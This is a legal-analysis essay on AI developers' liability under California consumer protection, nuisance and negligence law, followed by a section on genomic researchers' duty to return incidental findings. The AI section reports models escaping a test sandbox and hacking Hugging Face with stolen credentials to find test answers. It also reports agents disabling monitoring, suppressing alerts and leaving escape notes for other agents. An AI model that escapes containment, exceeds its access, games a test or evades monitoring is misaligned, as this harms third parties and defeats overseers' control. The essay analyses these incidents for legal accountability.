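Consumer protection law, unlike negligence law, concerns whether a company's public statements were true, so even a careful company can violate it. If a developer with the most secure test environment in the industry says that escape is impossible, and a model then escapes, the developer may not have been negligent, but it has made a false statement about safety. A competitor that accurately describes its flimsy test environment may be negligent but has not deceived anyone.

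California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. When the state sues over a fraudulent practice, it has to show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, but not that the company meant to deceive or that anyone relied on the statement or suffered harm. The state therefore largely avoids having to prove the elements that make negligence cases against AI developers difficult, especially duty and causation.

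The law can apply to statements that look more like public relations than advertising. In the 1990s Nike defended the working conditions at its Asian suppliers in press releases and letters. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the statements were false, and Nike argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected them. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, which has less protection, because Nike made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were false.

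Much of a system card or safety framework consists of factual claims about the developer's own operations, such as "we monitor every test", so *Kasky* makes it harder for developers to argue that these documents are outside consumer law. Judgements are harder to attack than these claims because they aren't simply true or false. A developer that rates a risk as low and explains its reasons has expressed an opinion about an uncertain matter, and a court may be reluctant to call it deceptive just because events turned out badly.

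### The Hugging Face attack

The events of July 2026 gave lawyers a chance to try these theories. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers so that it could measure how good they were at hacking. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network, and reached one with internet access. OpenAI says they then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the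 intrusion to its own test.

A negligence claim by Hugging Face would have been strong on foreseeability. The day before OpenAI disclosed the attack, it had reported that another of its unreleased models had escaped from a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had escaped from an isolated system after a researcher dared it to try. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that models hacking their way through a company's own infrastructure had been "one of the topics I was focused on" at OpenAI. Such evidence would better show what OpenAI should have expected than a general statement that AI is dangerous.

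Hugging Face, the most obvious victim, decided not to sue, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it. The lawsuits came instead from people the attack had not injured. A person with no injury cannot win a negligence case, which largely explains why these suits rest on unfair competition.

A group of state attorneys general acted first, writing to OpenAI on 4 August, two weeks after the company's disclosure. Their letter, published as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), quoted press reports that an AI agent had left notes on how other agents could escape OpenAI's restrictions, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer protection law.

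Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information, under its deceptive practices law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena refers to OpenAI's blog post about the attack as it stood on 6 August, and to Hugging Face's technical report as it stood on 19 August. Lawyers fix a date this way when they expect a page to change. The date matters in a deception case because the court has to compare what a company said at a given time with what was true then. OpenAI rewrote its safety framework after the attack, but the rule on later repairs may limit how plaintiffs can use that change, because it generally bars them from using such improvements to prove negligence.

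On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the attack. According to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), the group says that, to its knowledge, no AI has hacked it. It sued under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that OpenAI acted unlawfully by breaking a California statute against intentionally accessing computers and taking information from them without authorisation. It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from doing so again. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the attack "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

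This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised. It raises the question of whose intent counts when software does the hacking. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack inside a test, but there is no suggestion that anyone chose Hugging Face as a target. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that the same conduct by a foreign state would probably be a crime under federal law. But a foreign state would have meant to do it. A court could reason that OpenAI intended its models to break into computers and is responsible for where they went, or that it lacked the intent the statute requires. Unlike the state, the group must also show that it lost money or property because of the practice, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs.

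### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. The complaint does not plead negligence.

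In its deception argument, California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems, and that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If the state can prove that OpenAI promised constant oversight of these tests, the delay in discovering the attack would be powerful evidence against the company. The allegation about the strength of the test environment is less clear-cut, since a company can honestly believe that a barrier is strong until someone finds the flaw, although California does not have to prove dishonesty.

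The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In a negligence case, *Wright* would limit the force of that allegation. Here, California does not need to argue that OpenAI's policies amount to reasonable care. If OpenAI led the public to believe that it followed those policies when it did not, the violations help show that its statements were misleading. Deception law can therefore enforce a promise that goes beyond what negligence law requires.

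The complaint's caption cites two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, California's law requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. In the opening paragraphs, the state refers to internal policies but does not name the Preparedness Framework. KQED had reported in July that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support the unfair competition claim if the state proved one.

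Much of the state's material comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. NPR reports that the lawsuit draws on the company's reports, including incidents that it had begun to disclose voluntarily. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He also cites research that OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

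That research concerns AI systems in general, and other developers and governments need findings of this kind. It is limited as evidence of deception because a paper published in November does not show that an assurance given in the spring was false. OpenAI may simply have learned something in between. The October report is more damaging because it describes failures in the company's own monitoring. Neither document proves that OpenAI would have avoided a lawsuit by saying less, since Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

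California also relies on what OpenAI told the Attorney General's office. According to the state, the company said it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound comparable. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these as losses of control and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

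For its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. This resembles Learned Hand's comparison of the burden of a precaution with the expected loss, so evidence about custom and internal rules could return to the case through this claim. Much would depend on which harms and benefits the court weighed. Testing whether models can hack has considerable social value because it tells developers which models need safeguards, but testing them in a sandbox that leaks has much less. The state would want the court to weigh only the extra benefit of testing without better containment.

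The state wants orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If a million people saw a misleading statement and the court counted each viewer as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

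Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He listed steps the company had taken since the attack, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own models. In a negligence case, those incidents might help show that the whole industry found the problem difficult. They do not rebut the charge of deception, because a competitor's sandbox failures would not make OpenAI's statements about its own sandbox true. No court has ruled on either of California's claims.

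### Warnings as admissions

The nonprofits that sued five developers in November filed in the same court four days before California did. They are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, founded the organisation behind the September lawsuit and told Politico at the time that he would not limit his legal theory to OpenAI.

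The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. The incidents they list include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. California accuses OpenAI of reassuring the public too much, but these plaintiffs begin by arguing that the companies have been "frank" about the danger. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity.

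The plaintiffs use these statements to show that the companies know their systems do not reliably act as intended and that no dependable way to control them exists. Knowledge matters in most theories of liability, and a defendant will find it awkward to deny a risk that its chief executive has described in public. Still, a prediction about AI in general is weak evidence that a particular company broke the law. The reported incidents are better evidence because they concern what the models did.

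In an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, dated 10 November, Anthropic stated that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. Two days later, the nonprofits quoted this warning in their complaint. Securities law requires companies selling shares to warn investors about serious risks, and companies can be sued for leaving them out. Omitting the warning would have been legally riskier for Anthropic than including it, so quoting such warnings in lawsuits is unlikely to make companies disclose less to investors.

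The nonprofits ask only for court orders, and their language is sweeping: "Defendants must be stopped." A judge could find that some incidents involved unlawful access to computers and still refuse to halt the development of advanced AI, because halting it would be a far larger step than ordering five companies to secure their test environments. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, as must the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit.

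### Florida's negligence claim

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the defendants are five OpenAI companies and Altman personally. The ten counts include breaches of Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation.

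In its negligence counts, Florida challenges OpenAI's testing record. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 to beat a Google release by a day. It alleges that the company replaced the months of testing the model required with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. In a statement, the Florida Attorney General also says that OpenAI disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that the product was safe.

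These allegations could support several of the counts, each requiring different proof. For negligence, Florida must show that a reasonable developer would have tested for months. If the longer period comes from OpenAI's usual practice or its staff's recommendations, *Wright* suggests that it is only evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done. The state must then connect the shorter testing to actual injuries, for instance by showing that a longer evaluation would have revealed how the chatbot responds to people in distress over long conversations. For deception, it would be enough that OpenAI told users the product was safe when it was not. Strict liability would depend on whether the chatbot was defective, regardless of how long OpenAI had tested it.

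OpenAI is relying on the same tests and on its published scorecard to defend itself against the Raine family, so the two cases could depend partly on the same records. The scorecard can help OpenAI show that it tested for a particular danger, but it will not help much if internal records show that the company cut the testing short. Publishing the scorecard would then become part of the state's case that OpenAI misled the public. In October, OpenAI responded to the state lawsuits over ChatGPT by saying that it had built protections for children into the product and would continue to improve it. By November there were at least eight such lawsuits.

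Drawing on the case, National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) advises companies to keep thorough records of safety reviews and attempts to break their own models, because these will be their first line of defence. It also advises them to close the gap between what they tell users and what they know internally. The two pieces of advice belong together because records that contradict a company's public claims are evidence that it deceived users.

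### What courts have decided about chatbots

Courts had decided little about injuries from chatbots by early 2026. In *Garcia*, a federal judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025 after assuming the plaintiff's allegations were true and asking only whether they would support a claim. The judge treated the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq describes that question as still open, probably because the ruling rested on assumed facts. The parties settled before anyone had to prove that the design was defective or caused the death. In *Raine*, the San Francisco court had not yet ruled on duty, defect or causation. California's court administration had assigned a judge to consider whether to handle the growing number of ChatGPT injury cases together, a procedural step that does not indicate who is likely to win. The plaintiffs have borrowed much of their approach from lawsuits over social media,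 in which juries have already returned verdicts against Meta.

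## How genomic researchers came to expect a legal duty to disclose findings

Long before AI developers published safety frameworks, researchers who study human genes were asking whether their own voluntary practice could become a legal duty. The question arose from genome sequencing, which reads out a person's DNA. A researcher who sequences a participant's whole genome to study heart disease also obtains the genes that affect cancer, and may notice that the participant has a high risk of breast cancer. This is an incidental finding, a result that matters to a participant's health but lies outside the study's aims. If the researcher tells her, she can have more frequent screening; otherwise, she may learn of the risk only when she falls ill, and may then ask why nobody warned her. Offering participants findings about themselves, whether incidental or not, is called return of results.

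Researchers who use medical scans have incidental findings too. In one study of imaging research, about 40% of examinations showed something unexpected. But Pike, Rothenberg and Berkman explain in *Finding Fault?* (2014) that a scan can reveal only a few kinds of problem, while a genome can reveal dozens or hundreds. The first draft of the human genome cost about $2.5 billion. By the time they wrote, sequencing one person's genome cost less than $10,000, and researchers in fields from mental health to cancer were doing it.

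The findings differ greatly in value. One variant (a difference in the DNA sequence) may show that someone is prone to a fatal colon cancer that ordinary screening misses. Another may show a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease, which nobody could prevent in 2014. Most variants have no known meaning. Disclosure can also do harm, because a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment. *Legal Challenges in Precision Medicine* (McGrath, Peabody et al., 2021) describes the case of a woman who had a mastectomy and alleged that her doctor had misread her genetic tests. She settled for more than $600,000. Her case concerned medical care rather than research, but it shows why researchers feared lawsuits for disclosing findings as well as for withholding them.

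### From ethical advice to professional guidelines

Hardly anyone who studied the question thought that researchers should never return results. One argument for returning them is that a researcher is like a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pool and would only get their clothes wet. Another is that participants give their time and blood, so researchers owe them something in return. Pike and colleagues doubt the comparison with the drowning child, because working out whether a variant is dangerous took a lot of effort and few known findings would save a life.

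Others argued against an obligation. Research exists to produce knowledge that helps people in general, and returning individual results takes money and staff time away from that. Participants who receive personal results may also mistakenly believe that the study team is looking after them as a doctor would, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception.

Advisory bodies gradually settled on three conditions for returning a result: it should be accurate, it should matter seriously to the participant's health, and she should be able to do something about it. They disagreed about whether these conditions limited disclosure or required it. In 1999 the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission concluded that researchers should return a result only if it met the conditions. In 2004 a working group of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute concluded that researchers should not withhold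 a result that met them. Neither made clear how serious a risk had to be, or whether a finding counted if it mattered only to the participant's future children.

Practice did not keep up with the advice. Many consent forms said that participants would receive no individual results, and many others did not mention incidental findings. Researchers who did return incidental findings often did not say when they would do so.

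In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, a professional body, recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome for medical care always report a limited set of additional findings, regardless of the patient's age or what the patient or doctor preferred. The list covered 56 genes, including ones linked to inherited cancers and heart conditions. Critics objected that patients have a right not to know, and that the policy meant testing children for diseases that begin in adulthood. By 2017 the College's approach allowed patients to opt out, according to *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* (Mitchell, Ploem and colleagues, 2017). The European Society of Human Genetics instead advised laboratories to start with the genes relevant to the patient's illness, so that fewer incidental findings would come up.

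The College's list was for clinics, and the geneticists who drew it up said they had not designed it for research. It could still help a participant who sued a researcher, because a professional body had now named the findings that mattered, which earlier guidelines had left unclear.

### The warning of 2012

A year before the list appeared, Ellen Wright Clayton and Amy McGuire, two American specialists in law and medical ethics, had warned researchers that such advice might lead to a legal duty to return results. Pike and colleagues quote their prediction that "if these practices become routine, they will be legally required". Clayton and McGuire reasoned that guidelines and common practice would both be evidence against a researcher who kept silent, so a colleague who returned results out of kindness would help raise the standard of care.

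They did not want to ban the return of results, and accepted that it might be right to disclose a finding to prevent an imminent death or severe disability. They opposed a general obligation, at least for research on large biobanks, which are collections of stored samples and health data whose users may never meet the donors. They gave several reasons:

- A doctor has to act for the patient's benefit, but a researcher's job is to produce knowledge, and she should not put one participant's interests first if that gets in the way.
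- Research laboratories usually do not meet the quality rules that apply to tests used in medical care.
- Surveys in which participants say they want their results prove little, because many people who say they want a genetic test do not go on to take one.
- The duty could grow. If researchers had to search for findings outside their study, or contact people years later when new evidence changed the meaning of a variant, they would owe participants more than doctors owe patients.

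They also described how hard it was to return results even when researchers had decided to. In eMERGE, an American network of five research sites, a working group had agreed that returning certain findings would be appropriate. Four sites could identify the participants who had those findings, but by early 2012 none had told anyone. Some participants had not consented to receive results, some already knew their diagnosis, and in some cases the researchers thought disclosure would do more harm than good.

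The prediction does not address whether a researcher owes the participant a duty at all, which is the first question Pike and colleagues considered when they worked out how a lawsuit would go.

### Would a researcher owe a duty?

They imagined three participants:

- Arnold Adams has had a heart attack and joins a heart disease study. Dr Ames, a physician, meets him, sequences his genome and sees a rare variant that makes a certain anaesthetic potentially fatal to him. Ames does not tell him. A month later Arnold has heart surgery, receives that anaesthetic and dies.
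- Betsy Banks donates blood on condition that nobody attaches her name to it. Dr Bell, a scientist, finds a marker for breast cancer risk in "Specimen X". Betsy, who does not know about it, has a mammogram every two years, as guidelines advise for women at ordinary risk, instead of every year. She develops breast cancer and dies.
- Cal Crawford is a healthy volunteer in a cancer study with thousands of participants, none of whom meet the researcher, Dr Cruz. Cruz finds that Cal has a gene associated with Alzheimer's disease and does not tell him. Cal develops the disease fifteen years later.

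American law does not generally require people to help strangers or warn them of danger. Doctors are an exception because they must act in their patients' interests, which includes telling them about unexpected findings. Pike and colleagues did not think courts should treat researchers the same way. A researcher has to follow the study's protocol, which may mean giving some participants a placebo, and cannot simply do what is best for each one.

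They found a closer comparison in doctors whom an employer or insurer hires to examine someone. In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2004), a doctor read a woman's chest X-ray for a company that was considering hiring her. The X-ray showed abnormalities, but nobody told her, and about ten months later she learned that she had lung cancer. The Arizona Supreme Court held that the doctor owed her a duty of care even though she was not his patient, because he was in a unique position to prevent harm. In *Reed v. Bojarski* (2001), the New Jersey Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about a man whose prospective employer had told him he was in good health, although his X-ray showed a possible sign of lymphoma. He died eight months after the examination, at 28.

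A genomic researcher, like the doctors in these cases, may be the only person who can see a danger. But the doctors had agreed to assess a particular person's health, and that person would naturally take silence as good news. Few people who give blood to a cancer study would expect such an assessment, unless the researchers encouraged them to.

*Stanley* also weakens the 2012 prediction. The Arizona court said that rules of professional conduct may help to show the standard of care but are not a basis for imposing a duty. On that view, a guideline that researchers should return results would not be enough to give a participant a claim. Routine practice might still help her indirectly, because if most studies reported dangerous findings, she would have better grounds for relying on a researcher's silence as a sign that nothing dangerous was found.

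The outcome therefore depends largely on how a court would define the researcher's duty. If it asked only whether she had followed the custom of her profession, as courts traditionally did with doctors, a participant in 2014 would have lost, because researchers had no common practice. If it applied the broader approach of *Stanley*, it would weigh factors such as who could have prevented the harm, how burdensome a warning would have been, and whether the participant relied on getting one. Arnold's case is strong on this approach because Ames had met him, could easily have warned him, and was one of the few people who could have known. The other two cases are much weaker, because Bell did not know who Betsy was and Cruz could not have prevented Cal's disease.

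### Two lawsuits against researchers

Most courts that had considered researchers' duties to participants held that researchers must comply with the federal regulations on human research, which did not mention incidental findings. Maryland's highest court went further in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), a case about a study comparing ways to deal with lead paint in homes. It held that research can create a special relationship between researcher and participant, which requires the researcher to protect participants from unreasonable harm and tell them promptly about hazards. Some scholars saw this as a step towards a duty to return results. But the case concerned physical danger from the study itself, and the decision binds only courts in Maryland, as *The Legal Implications of Report Back in Household Exposure Studies* (2016) points out. Courts elsewhere have generally declined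 to extend it.

The facts of *Ande v. Rock*, decided by the Wisconsin Court of Appeals in 2002, are closer to the problem. From 1985, researchers in Wisconsin tested leftover blood from newborn babies for signs of cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. To test their belief that treating affected children's nutritional needs early would help, they told the parents of half the babies if the test was positive and offered them a nutritional plan. The Andes' daughter, born in 1993, tested positive, but nobody told them. They later had a second child with the disease. They sued, saying that if they had known the result, they would have had their daughter treated sooner and would not have had another child.

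The Andes lost on every claim. According to the passage of the ruling printed in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002), most of the defendants had some connection with the project but "had no relationship with the Andes". The researchers were testing for cystic fibrosis and deliberately withheld the result, so it was not an incidental finding. A participant whose researcher came across an unrelated risk would seem to have a weaker claim than the Andes, if the two had never met. The ruling applies less clearly to someone like Arnold, who had met his researcher.

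### What counts as a breach

If a researcher owed a duty to disclose findings, a jury would have to decide which findings a reasonable researcher would disclose, whether she must look for them or only report those she notices, and whether she must recheck old data as knowledge improves.

Another case about a medical examination, *Pehle v. Farm Bureau Life Insurance* (2005), shows how little a duty to disclose might require. A married couple applied for life insurance, and blood tests showed that both had HIV. The insurer told them it was rejecting them because of their blood tests, and offered to send the results to their doctor with their written authorisation. They did not ask for the results until the wife developed symptoms of AIDS two years after the test. A federal appeals court held that the insurer had to tell them enough to make a reasonable applicant inquire further, and that a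 jury could decide whether it had done so.

That legal test is hard to apply to a genome. An HIV test gives a fairly clear answer, while a genome may contain thousands of variants, most of which only change the probability of a disease or have no known effect. A letter that mentioned all of them would make any recipient want to inquire further but would not help her much.

### Causation and the value of a lost chance

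The participant must also prove that disclosure would probably have prevented the injury. Pike and colleagues thought this so difficult to show that only a rule called loss of chance could help participants. That rule lets a patient whose doctor carelessly reduced her chance of a good outcome recover damages for the lost chance, even if she would probably have died with proper care.

Suppose 85 out of 100 women like Betsy would survive with yearly mammograms, and 75 would survive with one every two years. Of the 25 who die under the less frequent screening, yearly mammograms would have saved 10. Given that Betsy died, the probability that a warning would have saved her is 10/25, or 40%. The ordinary rule requires more than 50%, so her family would get nothing. Under loss of chance, the court subtracts her chance of survival without the warning from her chance with it, which gives 85% − 75%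 = 10%. If full damages were $2 million, her family would receive $200,000.

Pike and colleagues went too far in saying that a participant could succeed only in a state that accepts this rule. Arnold would almost certainly have survived the operation with a different anaesthetic, so his family could prove causation in the ordinary way if the surgeon would have acted on the warning. In *Genomic medicine and the "loss of chance" medical malpractice doctrine*, Wagner and Meyer (2021) give the supporting example of a patient who would have had a 70% chance of avoiding a heart attack with a timely diagnosis but had only a 10% chance without one. She can probably recover under the traditional rule.

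The rule still matters for cases like Betsy's, and it has become more common. Pike and colleagues cited a count of 22 states in favour and 16 against. Wagner and Meyer found that by late 2019, 29 states had adopted it and 15 had rejected it. Maryland, whose court decided *Grimes*, was among those that had rejected it. Courts have applied the rule almost entirely to medical malpractice, so a research participant would have to persuade a judge to extend it.

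Cal could not recover under either rule, because no treatment available in 2014 would have changed his outcome. He might say he would have lived differently, but courts would find it hard to put a monetary value on that. Pike and colleagues also mention an argument that could defeat even a good claim. If a participant had never joined the study, she would not have learned of the variant either, so the researcher's silence arguably left her no worse off. A court might accept that about Betsy, but less readily about a participant who had put off seeing a doctor because she thought the researchers would tell her if anything was wrong.

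Pike and colleagues saw a small possibility of liability under the law as it stood in 2014. They expected that possibility to grow as guidelines became more specific and more researchers returned results.

### Saying in advance what participants will receive

To make the law more predictable, they proposed that every consent form should state which incidental findings, if any, the researchers would return. Researchers could choose among three policies:

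- returning nothing;
- handing over the entire sequence without interpretation;
- returning the findings on a specified expert list.

An institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, would have to accept the choice. A researcher would then meet her legal duty by doing what the consent form said, and could be negligent if she did not. Researchers who made vaguer promises, such as to return anything "clinically actionable", would take on a heavier duty. If the form did not cover disclosure, courts would usually decide case by case what the researcher owed.

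This would give researchers certainty, but it would sometimes harm participants. Pike and colleagues admit that if a board had approved a policy of returning no findings, Ames could let Arnold go into surgery without a warning and face no liability. They thought a clear rule was worth the distress that such rare cases would cause. A review board might refuse to approve the policy for a study like Ames's, where the researcher meets the participants and could easily warn them, but their protection would then depend on the board.

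Federal rules also forbid researchers to make participants waive their legal rights, and a form saying that participants won't receive results somewhat resembles a waiver. Pike and colleagues reply that the form would be evidence of what the researcher had agreed to do, and would not excuse her for doing it carelessly. The other weakness, which they acknowledge, is that people understand even good consent forms poorly. A participant who signed a form without understanding it may still assume that silence means good health. Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system that searches the genomes in its research biobank for treatable risks, addresses this more directly by telling participants that "no news means no news".

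American regulators have since adopted part of the idea. The revised Common Rule, the main federal regulation on human research, requires researchers to say during the consent process whether they will return results (Lang and Zawati, 2022, *Returning individual research results in international direct-to-participant genomic research*), but it does not require them to return any. Since courts have mostly judged researchers by the federal regulations, a researcher who says plainly that she will return nothing is probably in a better legal position now than in 2014.

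### Did practice become routine?

The 2012 prediction was conditional on returning results becoming routine, and the practice has become much more common in large projects. *Return of results in genomic research using large-scale or whole genome sequencing* (Wolf and Green, 2023) describes it as common for genomic researchers to offer results. The eMERGE network, which had returned no results by early 2012, reported its first experiences of doing so in *Returning Results in the Genomic Era* (Wiesner, Rahm and colleagues, 2020). Other American programmes that return results include All of Us and the Department of Veterans Affairs' Million Veteran Program, according to *Returning genetic risk information for hereditary cancers to participants* (2025).

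Participants have also been more interested than Clayton and McGuire expected. The same article describes a project in Estonia in which researchers contacted 180 people from a national biobank who carried dangerous variants in genes linked to breast cancer. More than 100 took part, and 100 of them, over half of those contacted, saw a cancer specialist. But in *Return of Participants' Incidental Genetic Research Findings* (2023), an asthma study in an American Indian community, researchers looked for willing recipients and found only one.

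Outside the big programmes, practice is still uneven. *Genomic Data Governance Challenges Between Research and Clinical Care*, a review of published studies, found that researchers often decide case by case whether to return results. In one project designed to return results, 89 physicians, or about 66%, said they had not done so, most often because they thought the results did not matter to the patient or family. A plaintiff could probably show a custom of returning results among large biobanks that had planned and paid for it, but not yet among genomic researchers in general.

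### Did the courts follow?

In medical care, where the case for a duty is stronger, courts have not gone as far as many feared. Laboratories that test patients sometimes learn later that a variant they had called uncertain is dangerous. Sentell and Zawati (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*, report that no court has imposed liability for failing to reanalyse a clinical test or to contact a patient again with an updated result. Clayton, Appelbaum and colleagues, in *Does the law require reinterpretation and return of revised genomic results?* (2021), had found no case, statute or regulation that created a duty to do either. But they kept to the reasoning behind Clayton's 2012 warning and told doctors and laboratories that the standard of care would rise as more of them reinterpreted old results.

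In *Williams v. Quest/Athena*, the best-known lawsuit in this area, a laboratory tested a boy's DNA and reported a variant of unknown significance. After he died, his mother sued, arguing that published studies had already linked the variant to disease and that a correct report would have led to different treatment. The laboratory won. Sentell and Zawati say that the court found too little evidence that the classification had caused the death. McGrath and colleagues say that it found too little evidence that the variant was harmful, so no reasonable jury could find negligence. The difference matters because a ruling on causation alone would leave open whether the laboratory was careless. McGrath and colleagues write that the court relied on the reasons they give "among other things", so it may have ruled on both points.

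Neither version deals much with a duty to revisit old results, since the mother complained mainly about the original report. A duty to update is also more demanding than a duty to disclose a danger the researcher has already seen, and only the duty to disclose would help someone like Arnold. Courts could refuse to make laboratories revisit old results and still find Ames liable.

American law on research results does not seem to have moved much either. *Genomic Data Governance Challenges* found several studies stressing that researchers have no obligation to return genomic results. *From Genetics to Genomics* (2020) calls the question of whether researchers must look for incidental findings and offer them to participants "an evolving one". Lang and Zawati identify the Common Rule's consent requirement as probably the clearest federal position. Ethical consensus has grown, however, and the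 American Society of Human Genetics now recommends that researchers try to contact participants again if a reinterpreted result could affect their medical care.

So the prediction has not come true so far, but it has not been thoroughly tested, because many of the diseases at issue appear decades after sequencing. A participant whose researcher withheld a finding in 2015 may not fall ill until 2040, and would then have to discover that the researcher had known. Wagner and Meyer reviewed 202 American genetic malpractice cases decided up to 2016. About 70% concerned tests before or just after birth, and only 14 involved diseases that begin in adulthood. Few patients, let alone research participants, had sued over the kind of risk on the College's list.

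### Countries that wrote the duty into law

Outside the United States, a duty to return research results more often came from legislators and ministries. *Can I be sued for that?* (2014) described a clear legal obligation emerging internationally but no explicit duty in the United States. In 2019, Lang and Zawati's research team asked a legal expert in each of 31 countries about the rules there. The law requires researchers to return individual results unless the participant declines, according to the experts in nine countries: Australia, Brazil, Denmark, India, Peru, Qatar, South Africa, Spain and Switzerland.

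The rules in the survey's "requires" category vary considerably. In Denmark, a Ministry of Health order obliges researchers to tell participants if they discover important information about their health, with narrow exceptions. Swiss law gives participants a right to learn of results that concern their health. Brazil's rule is in guidelines on the ethics of genetic research. Australia is also in this category, although its researchers must only "consider" returning results. France is classed as "other", although it requires return unless the participant declines. Reclassifying both countries would still leave nine in the "requires" category. None of the 31 countries clearly prohibits returning individual results.

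In five other countries, including Canada and China, the law did not address disclosure, but participants generally expected to receive their results. In these countries, that expectation might become a legal duty, as Clayton and McGuire feared, but a single survey cannot show whether this is happening.

The situation is similar in the United Kingdom, where judges also made most of the negligence law. Mitchell and colleagues found no established duty to return incidental findings there in 2017, even for doctors. A Council of Europe treaty entitles people to know what others have learned about their health, including through research, but the United Kingdom has not signed it. Mitchell and colleagues thought British courts might well impose a duty on researchers whose work is closely combined with patient care, as in the 100,000 Genomes Project, which sequenced the genomes of National Health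 Service patients for both diagnosis and research.

International bodies have moved towards recommending, but not requiring, that researchers return results to participants. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets standards for sharing genetic data, approved a policy that favours returning results participants can act on. Lewis, Knoppers and Green (2021), in *An international policy on returning genomic research results*, call it the first such policy from an international body. The policy ties the pace of change to each country's medical standards and urges funders to set money aside.

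Legislation settles whether researchers have a duty to disclose findings, which American participants would still have to argue in court, but it has not made the duty easy to follow. According to *Return of individual genomic research results* (2019), a review of laws and policies in several countries, attempts to clarify researchers' responsibilities had replaced uncertainty about ethics with uncertainty about compliance. Lawmakers mixed words such as "must", "should" and "may", and ethics committees interpreted the same rules differently.

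## What the genomic case does and does not show about AI developers

An AI safety researcher who notices a danger and keeps quiet is in much the same position as Dr Ames, who saw the variant in Arnold's genome and let him go into surgery. However, nobody seems to have published a full comparison of the two situations. Kierans and colleagues draw lessons about AI liability from nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. Any lesson from genomics is therefore an argument from general principles of tort law, and no court has considered it.

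### Who created the danger

Tort law treats people who create a risk differently from people who fail to reduce one. In an example from Abraham and Kendrick (2023), a driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is liable, but a bystander who does not help usually is not.

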